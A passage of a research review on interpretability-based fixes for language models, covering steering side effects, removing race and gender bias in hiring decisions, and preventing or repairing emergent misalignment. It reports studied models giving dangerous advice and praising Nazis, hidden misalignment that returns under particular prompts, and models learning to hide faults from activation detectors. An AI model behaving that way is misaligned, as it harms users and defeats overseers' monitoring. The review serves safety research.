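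Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They used directions found by averaging and covered 67 behaviours in three models, with another model scoring the replies. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. Many of these changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, but random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

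Developers often guess whether steering one behaviour will affect another by checking how similar the two directions are. In this study, similarity explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. One reason is that two behaviours can affect each other differently. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased admissions of uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made replies less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same whichever one the developer steers along, so it can't predict both results.

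Low similarity to the refusal direction was not evidence of safety either. This is a reason to be cautious about methods like that of Kim and colleagues, who made their edit perpendicular to the refusal direction and reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a push at one layer changes the activations a few layers later:

predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W v_i) · r_j

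v_i is the steering direction, W is a matrix that maps it to the later layer, and r_j is a direction that detects behaviour j there. Both W and r_j come from ordinary text, without any steering. Swapping the two behaviours now gives a different answer. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. It was worse at predicting size than a simple list of which behaviours tend to change most, though making that list requires steering first. These predictions can help a developer decide what to test, but they can't replace the tests because at least a fifth of the predicted increases and decreases were wrong.

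### Bias without a feature of its own

Better feature selection has made steering more effective, but it hasn't solved the problem of side effects that Anthropic found in 2024. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the common practice of choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour misses better ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows that the spacing of feature directions partly predicts how much steering a feature needs, though the prediction weakens in deep layers. Neither result guarantees that steering a feature will change only the intended behaviour.

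A more basic difficulty is that the right feature may not exist. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines a model that makes credit decisions. The researchers searched sparse autoencoders at four layers for features that responded differently to Black and white applicants, after allowing for differences relevant to credit, and found none related to race. Yet steering showed that information about race could affect the model's decisions. The model may spread that information over many features, each too weakly related to race to stand out. In that case no rule for picking a single feature would work, and a developer would do better to look for a direction by comparing applicants who differ only in race.

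## Race and gender bias in hiring decisions: neutralising a known direction

Employers already use language models to screen job applications. In the United States, federal law generally forbids them to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, so the law defines what an edit should achieve. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the screening company Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

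Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found directions for race and gender inside language models by comparing texts about different groups, and neutralised those directions while the models ran. This greatly reduced a bias in hiring decisions that written instructions had failed to prevent, which makes the experiment a strong case for internal edits.

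### Bias despite four instructions

The researchers took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and made four versions of each, with names and pronouns suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. The model then decided whether to interview each candidate. Each comparison between two groups therefore uses about 222 pairs, so one changed decision moves the gap in interview rates by about 0.45 percentage points.

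Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned at length against discriminating for or against historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of fair hiring.

When the prompt contained little about the employer, the gaps in interview rates were small, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from the careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent. With such details, the gaps averaged up to 12 percentage points across the four instructions and reached 15 points with a single instruction. Any substantial bias the details produced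 favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size in the three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

No instruction worked best in every case. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B was 4 points under the long warning and 14 under the legal reminder. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 11 points under the warning and 6 under the reminder.

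The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a reason for a decision. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" because the skills from a military career would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

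### Moving every score to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which moves each activation to a neutral value along a direction instead of to zero. They found the directions from short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the two groups, giving r_A and r_B, and calculated

u = (r_A − r_B) / σ, rescaled to length one

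b = (r_A·u + r_B·u) / 2

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation, which measures how much that number normally varies. The direction is u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores along u. The last line moves any activation h to that midpoint.

Suppose activations have two numbers, the group averages are (8, 6) and (2, 4), and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The difference between the averages is (6, 2). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and rescaling to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages have scores of 9.6 and 4.4 along u, so the midpoint is b = 7.

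Suppose the same résumé produces the activation (8, 9) with a name from group A and (4, 2) with a name from group B. These score 12 and 4. The edit subtracts 5u from the first and adds 3u to the second, giving (5, 5) and (5.8, 4.4), which both score 7.

Later layers might still distinguish the candidates along another direction. After the edit, the group averages in this example are (6.44, 3.92) and (3.56, 6.08). They would be identical if u had pointed from one average to the other, without the division by σ. Karvonen and Marks kept the division because it reduced the loss of general knowledge in Google's Gemma-3 models.

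Plain removal would set both scores to zero, far outside the range of 4.4 to 9.6 between the group averages. The activation (8, 9) would move by 12 instead of 5, and later layers would receive an input unlike any in training. In early trials, removal worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. The researchers suspect this happened because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, in which case setting a score to zero may be a very large change.

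*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) had reported a similar problem in a smaller model, Gemma 2B. Nguyen and Tan found 500 directions that together carried information about race. Deleting them made the model reject every job applicant, but so did deleting 500 random directions. Replacing each applicant's values along the race directions with the average over all races reduced bias by 38 per cent and left the acceptance rate nearly unchanged.

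### What the edit achieved

Karvonen and Marks applied their edit at every layer and every token, with separate directions for race and gender. The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates. The other figures are percentages, and MMLU is the test of general knowledge.

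| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7 | 32.9 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 75.2 |

Across all the tests, the remaining bias was typically under 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent. These limits apply to averages over the four instructions, in which opposite biases cancel out, but an employer would use only one instruction. After the edit, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 points with one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 points with another. The largest gap with a single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B. That is a net difference of 12 decisions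 in 222 pairs, so some of it may be chance.

The edit also changed how many candidates got interviews. Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48 per cent of White candidates and 59 per cent of Black candidates, and afterwards it accepted 67 per cent of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this one, because both groups ended up above the favoured group's earlier rate. Mistral's acceptance rate instead fell to about 33 per cent for both groups, slightly below its earlier rate for White candidates. An employer would need to check how many candidates an edited model accepts as well as whether it treats groups alike.

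In a further test, the researchers signalled race indirectly by adding membership of a college's alumni technology network to résumés without names. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown and Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the same edit, with directions found from other texts, Mistral favoured candidates from the other colleges by 1 point and Gemma-3 12B by 2.1 points. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but editing the race direction would probably not have had this effect if race had played no part.

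This result matters because deleting names is a common way to anonymise applications. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) finds that hobbies, volunteering and languages can also reveal gender and ethnicity in anonymised résumés.

### Later tests of the same bias

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the edit, but several groups have since tested for the bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumés and found biases of about 3 to 5 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, which the models seldom acknowledged in their reasoning. In other cases the models mentioned race or gender, if only to dismiss them, so written reasoning is sometimes more informative than it was in the original study.

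Their search also found that QwQ-32B accepted 4 percentage points more candidates when their résumés showed greater ability in Spanish, a preference nobody had listed beforehand. Whether that is unfair depends on the job, but a developer who neutralised only race and gender might never notice the preference.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, with 24,024 matched pairs per model for race. Their prompts gave the firm, job title and location but no description of company culture. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured the other group, by up to 3 points on race and 5.8 on gender. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found no significant differences between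 groups when it varied race and gender on 111 IT résumés. Whether a model shows bias as large as Karvonen and Marks found therefore depends on the model and the prompt, so a developer should measure the bias before editing anything.

### Prompts and fine-tuning as alternatives

Every test, with or without the edit, included the anti-bias instructions in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows what the edit adds to those instructions, but not how well the edit works alone or how much the instructions helped.

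Other studies give reasons to distrust prompts. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma 2B not to discriminate, its racial bias in hiring rose from 8.6 to 20.3 on a scale from 0 to 50. Some stronger wordings made the model reject every applicant. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that asking Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers reduced the carry-over of its underlying bias about nationality and physical appearance but increased it for sexual orientation.

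Nguyen and Tan's edit was fragile too. When they presented college applications as bulleted lists instead of sentences, replacing the race values with their average cut the acceptance rate from 41 per cent to under 4 per cent. Karvonen and Marks knew of this weakness, which is partly why they found their directions in invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Their edit was much less fragile, but they used larger models and fewer directions, and edited every layer instead of one, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

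Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edit with corrective fine-tuning. This is a serious gap, because a developer can easily produce matched résumés and train a model to give both versions the same answer. The edit does have an advantage, which is that its directions can come from simple scenarios. With anti-bias instructions, the models showed almost no bias in scenarios like these, so fine-tuning on them would have had little to correct. Fine-tuning would need examples detailed enough to bring the bias out, and it might still not remove bias triggered by details those examples left out.

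The nearest comparison, *BiasGym* (2025), is from outside hiring. It tested internal edits on sentences containing stereotypes and found that they did best overall, though an unlearning method called BiasUnlearn did about as well. Fine-tuning can also make bias worse. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) studied models that match people to jobs and found that training a model to imitate another model's outputs increased measured bias, while training it to classify matches as relevant or not had no detectable effect.

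Even successful training may leave the bias easy to restore. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* examined mortgage decisions by Gemma-3 12B, which treated matched applicants alike, whatever race their names suggested. But at some layers, strongly steering applications with White-associated names towards the average for Black-associated names turned nearly all approvals into refusals. Steering the other way had much less effect. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 weights in a single layer also made the model consistently biased. Training had apparently suppressed the influence of race on the decision without removing the information about race. An edit that neutralises this information might last longer, but Karvonen and Marks did not test theirs after further training.

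A more immediate obstacle is that the edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for bias but could not edit them. An employer that uses one of these models could not edit it either. It would need the model's developer to apply the edit, or it would have to switch to a model with public weights.

### Whether a model should ignore race and gender

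Karvonen and Marks define fairness as giving the same answer to matched résumés. A model can meet this standard and still disadvantage a group. For example, a model that marks down career breaks would treat a man and a woman with the same break identically, but it would reject more women if women take more breaks. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research by Raghavan and colleagues showing that hiring tools can have such effects even when their inputs exclude protected attributes.

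Removing more information would not necessarily solve this. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that an attribute such as race can be entangled with content relevant to the task, and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that thorough removal often means neutralising many directions, which can make what remains less useful. The hiring edit neutralised one direction for race and one for gender, and the tests covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women.

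There is also an objection to the aim of treating all groups identically. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fair treatment sometimes requires a model to recognise differences between groups. For example, a shop that bans headwear at work may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks reward models for treating all groups identically, and that methods for reducing bias can make models worse at questions where the groups differ. MMLU was not designed to measure this harm, so the small losses in the table don't rule it out.

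A model's ability to recognise race or gender may be partly separable from its bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B that helped it link names to genders. In one case this reduced gender stereotypes about professions by 6 per cent without making the model worse at recognising gender from names. Some of their edits meant to reduce stereotypes about education increased the bias. A developer can also limit the harm from the hiring edit by switching it on for résumé screening and off when a user asks the same model about discrimination law.

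## Emergent misalignment: a short retraining compared with edits during and after training

The hiring experiment did not show whether fine-tuning would have worked as well as the edit. Researchers have tried both against emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad answer. It has been hard to find an edit that works better than a very short fine-tune.

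### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned responses at roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate was lower, at 4.7 per cent, for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

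Training on secure answers to the same requests did not cause this damage. Training on the insecure answers did not cause it either, on the original tests, when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the assistant's apparent intention matters, since an assistant that writes flawed code on request need not be malicious.

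The training data doesn't have to be code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment.

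### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its middle layer. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the original model with each feature to see which ones made it misbehave.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get round a model's rules by giving it a character to play. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others among the ten strongest concerned sarcasm.

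They think a model learns many characters during pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance can then make that advice more probable by strengthening one of these villains, which also affects the model's answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

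Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) put this reduction at around 85 per cent in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Wang and colleagues chose the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less, so the edit could reduce the quality of the answers somewhat.

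The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas the tests showed no misalignment until bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. But the researchers had found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. A developer looking for a different fault would first need to know which feature to watch.

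### Thirty-five steps of good examples

Wang and colleagues also tried corrective fine-tuning, training the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous answer. Their paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four would make 140. On any of these counts, the secure-code training used at most a thirtieth as many examples as the insecure-code training. It was also a far smaller job than the $81 fine-tune priced earlier.

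Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent, although it came from a different subject. The model trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. Good examples from another subject may therefore stop the bad behaviour from spreading without fully undoing the original training. In a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

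The retraining did not use the toxic persona feature. The researchers only needed to know that the model misbehaved and to have some correct answers to train it on.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such a repair can leave some misalignment that standard tests miss. They retrained the misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it passed those tests almost perfectly. They then added a system prompt asking for each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the data that had made the model misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, but only to 0.41 per cent, so the repair had still removed nearly all of the problem.

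Mixing good examples with the bad ones, instead of training on the good ones afterwards, mostly hid the fault. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard tests but 22.3 per cent of the time with the Python prompt. A developer therefore has to test a repaired model with prompts that resemble the data that caused the fault.

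Fine-tuning doesn't always work so well. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that, for a model that handles both images and text, one round of fine-tuning on good examples cut the misalignment score only from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering reduced it by less.

Results for edits to other finished models are mixed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers made Llama-3.3-70B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty cut the misaligned rate from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 with one method and 20.8 with another. The model did not fully recover, even though steering also raised its score on a separate honesty test above the original model's.

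Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. This cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the persona direction at every layer cut misaligned answers to 3 per cent but made more answers incoherent. A direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not help, so a developer can't assume one persona direction will repair every case.

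### Supplying the persona during training

Chen and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the fault during fine-tuning, rather than repair it afterwards. Their method, preventative steering, uses a persona vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find the vector for "evil", a researcher asks the model the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, then subtracts the average activations under the helpful prompt from those under the evil one. During fine-tuning, the researcher adds this vector at a chosen layer to steer the model towards evil.

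A simple case shows why adding the evil vector during training can prevent a model from becoming evil. Suppose the bad training examples are most probable when the model scores 4 along the evil direction, and the original model scores 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the model scored 4 without any added vector. If the researcher adds a vector that supplies the 4, training no longer pushes the weights in that direction. When training ends, the researcher stops adding the vector and the score returns to 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method in the same way.

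Kaczér and colleagues independently tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B, using four training sets that each contained bad answers in one field. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning with good examples from other fields added as an extra 5 per cent of the data. They chose examples whose answers were much less probable under misaligned models than under an aligned one.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. "Broad" means answers to general questions, where lower is better. "Narrow" means answers in the field of the training set. A high narrow percentage means the model still learned its assigned task, which in this experiment was to give bad answers.

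| Training set | Broad, no protection | Broad, steering | Broad, good examples | Narrow, no protection | Narrow, steering | Narrow, good examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Preventative steering cut broad misalignment by an average of 96.6 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for the good examples, and produced fewer incoherent answers. But it also stopped the model from learning much of the narrow task in three of the four fields. That does no harm when the task is giving bad legal advice, but it suggests that steering could also block something the developer wants the model to learn, if it is closely related to the unwanted trait. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the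 small differences may not mean much.

The effect of preventative steering on harmless tasks depended on the type of training. It did not hinder fine-tuning on algebra with redefined symbols, and a model learning to answer questions in Faroese scored 48.8 per cent with it and 41.6 per cent without it. But it stopped a smaller Qwen model from improving at school mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model's score rose from 66 to 91 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning, but stayed at 66 with the evil vector at a low strength and fell to 38 at the strength used in the other tests. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own answers while the vector is active, and a model pushed towards evil may seldom write one that earns a reward.

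Finding the vector took less than one chip-hour. Inoculation prompting needs no vector, because it supplies the trait through an instruction in the training prompts, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which is left out after training. It did not interfere with reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it protected the 7-billion-weight model poorly, reducing broad misalignment caused by training on medical data only from 19.8 to 9.8 per cent.

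Drake and Eberstadt got better results on insecure code from a different inoculation prompt, which presented the code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 per cent to none in the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. But Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave under some innocent system prompts. They did not test preventative steering for the same weakness.

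### Removing or penalising the persona during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits a model's activations while it trains. Researchers find directions in the activations, using a sparse autoencoder or a statistical method that identifies the directions of greatest variation. They choose the ones that represent something unwanted and remove them at every training step.

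If training changed the weights to push the activation along a removed direction, the removal would cancel the push. That weight change would not make the training examples more probable, so training would not reinforce it. After training, the researchers switch the removal off.

Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues cut misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. In their own version, Drake and Eberstadt removed a single persona direction from the general-purpose Qwen model. Broad misalignment was 2.0 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0 per cent of cases, against 10.4 per cent in the comparison run, so it kept most of the narrow skill. They did not measure the effect on a broad range of other abilities.

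They also subtracted the persona vector during training on bad medical advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24 to 50 per cent in the 7-billion-weight one. Subtracting random directions of the same size caused no increase.

The earlier example suggests why. If the researcher subtracts 4 and the training examples still favour a score of 4, the weights have to supply 8, and the model keeps that 8 when the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt take the result as a warning against removing directions too, but removal sets the score to zero whatever the weights supply, so the weights can't compensate for it. Their experiment doesn't show that removal would have failed on the medical data.

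Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the activations alone and charge the model for strengthening unwanted features. They began by deliberately making a copy of Llama-3.1-8B misaligned. By comparing it with the original, they found 20 features that could both cause and repair the misbehaviour. For features that rise with misalignment, they added this penalty to the training objective:

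penalty = Σ max(0, f_i(new) − f_i(original))²

A feature that rises from 2 to 5 adds a penalty of 9, and one that falls from 2 to 1 adds none. For features that fall as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Across six training sets, the penalty cut broad misalignment by an average of 93 per cent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4 per cent. Using features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from training on other subjects. The penalty balanced safety and performance on the narrow task better than preventative steering, steering after training or inoculation prompting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not include a short corrective fine-tune in that comparison.

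### Why these methods don't replace training

Preventative steering, concept ablation and feature penalties all change what a model learns during training, so they can prevent misalignment but can't repair a model that is already misaligned. The developer would have to repeat the faulty fine-tune using one of these methods. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred good examples would usually be simpler.

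Steering after training works on a finished model and doesn't require the data that caused the fault. But the misaligned weights remain, so anyone who runs the model without the edit gets the misbehaviour back. With preventative steering, the model needs no edit when it runs. Kaczér and colleagues note that preventative steering removed about 95 per cent of misalignment in their tests, compared with the 85 per cent OpenAI achieved by steering GPT-4o after training. These figures come from different models and tests, so they are weak evidence that prevention works better.

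Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied the same idea to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. If the pairs would make replies that mention goblins three times as likely, and steering already makes them three times as likely during training, the model has nothing left to learn about goblins. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins by altering 5 per cent of its training data, and it then did so in half its answers on one set of tests. Steering during training, inoculation prompting and subtracting a goblin score from the reward each reduced the habit substantially.

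They also tried to prevent habits that the model picked up from ordinary preference data, such as heavy use of bold text and tables. Changing the reward and leaving the relevant tokens out of training gave the most consistent results, ahead of steering. Changing the activations may therefore not be the best way to intervene, even during training.

Stopping the run earlier is another option, and researchers have tested it on much larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports repeated tests of models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights), during fine-tuning on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared, and in the worst case 75 per cent. Early stopping needs no knowledge of the model's internals, but the developer has to know what misalignment to test for, and the usual tests might miss misbehaviour that appears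 only with certain prompts. The evidence here for internal edits during training comes only from models with up to 32 billion weights.

### Whether training should use internal signals

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants developers to use interpretability to shape training. Its *Intentional design* compares training to "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers find out only afterwards what their choices of data and rewards have produced. If they could see and control what a model was learning, they might have less to repair.

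Critics call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes their objection that if a developer penalises bad thoughts detected in a model's activations, the model may learn to have the same thoughts where the detector misses them. The fault would then remain, and the developer could no longer use the detector to find it.

This can happen without any intention on the model's part. For example, a behaviour might depend on the sum of two numbers in the activation, while the detector measures only the first. Changing the numbers from (5, 0) to (0, 5) keeps the behaviour but brings the detector's reading to zero. If the training examples favour the behaviour and the penalty depends on the detector, training will favour that change.

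Misalignment also gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their models for longer, even with a strong penalty on the 20 features and all the layers after the penalised one frozen. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's removed the misalignment, so it apparently passed through the layer via features outside the original 20. Those 20 had become a poor guide to whether the model was safe. A new search using the same method found some of the other features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

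*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports a direct test of the objection. The researchers trained models against probes, simple detectors that read activations. The probes could still detect toxicity after preference training. They no longer worked well after fine-tuning on examples, but new probes trained on the altered model were highly accurate. Training a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, though, and these are easy to collect for toxic language but much harder to collect for a fault that nobody has noticed.

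The objection also applies to some methods more than others. A feature penalty, or a reward that subtracts a feature's score, directly trains the model to produce a low reading. Preventative steering doesn't, since no part of its training objective depends on a detector. Concept ablation doesn't either, but the model can still reach the same result through a direction that the researchers haven't removed. Goodfire's approach, as its critics describe it, splits each proposed change to the weights into meaningful parts and applies only some of them. This would avoid the problem only if the fault could not pass through parts that Goodfire had misunderstood.

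Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that using internals this way could help safety and that not studying it would be a mistake. He doesn't claim to know whether developers should do it on frontier models. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the critics' case against the straightforward version for language models, but defends research on other designs. It points out that people can feel rewarded by believing a distant friend is happy, so the human brain seems to connect some of its internal states to its reward system.

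Developers can limit the risk by keeping some of their tools out of training and using them only for inspection. For emergent misalignment, they can often avoid the risk because a corrective fine-tune on good examples uses no internal signals. Nanda doubts that frontier developers will train on internal signals soon, since they would have to change highly optimised training software and would want a large benefit for doing so.

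## Hazardous knowledge: filtering the data and retraining, or editing the finished model

Training on a few hundred good examples can stop a model from behaving maliciously, but it doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge, as developers want to do for some subjects. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or how to break into a computer network, may refuse most requests to do so but still comply when a user finds the right prompt. The risk is greater when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further and nobody can screen its output.

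The developer can pretrain a new model on data that leaves the subject out, or try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Many experiments on both methods use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless, but they cover topics close to dangerous knowledge.

### Leaving out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dangerous biology. Their filter first flags documents that contain enough terms from a keyword list, which another model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. This step flagged about 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A small classifier can then clear the harmless ones. For one version of the model, the researchers skipped the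 classifier and removed every flagged document. For another, they used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips. Filtering the 20 trillion tokens of training text for the 200-billion-weight model priced earlier in the same way would take about 105,000 chip-hours and cost $210,000. The model would then have to be retrained, which would cost $67 million.

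On WMDP's biology questions, the filtered models did no better than chance when ranking the full text of the answers. With lettered options, filtering lowered the score less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they show signs of the unwanted subject. Neither method did much harm to general knowledge.

Filtering held up much better than circuit breaking when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from it. A developer that relied on circuit breaking could bring the knowledge back by accident in a routine update.

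### Leaving out single tokens

Dropping a whole document is wasteful if only one sentence in it is dangerous, and keeping it lets the model learn from that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filter single tokens. The model maximises

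Σ m_t log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

which is the usual pretraining objective with a switch, m_t, added. The switch is 0 for a token on the unwanted subject and 1 for any other, so the model never learns to predict the unwanted tokens. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaces those tokens, and the model can't even read them.

Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They measured the result as a loss of compute efficiency:

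slowdown = C / C′

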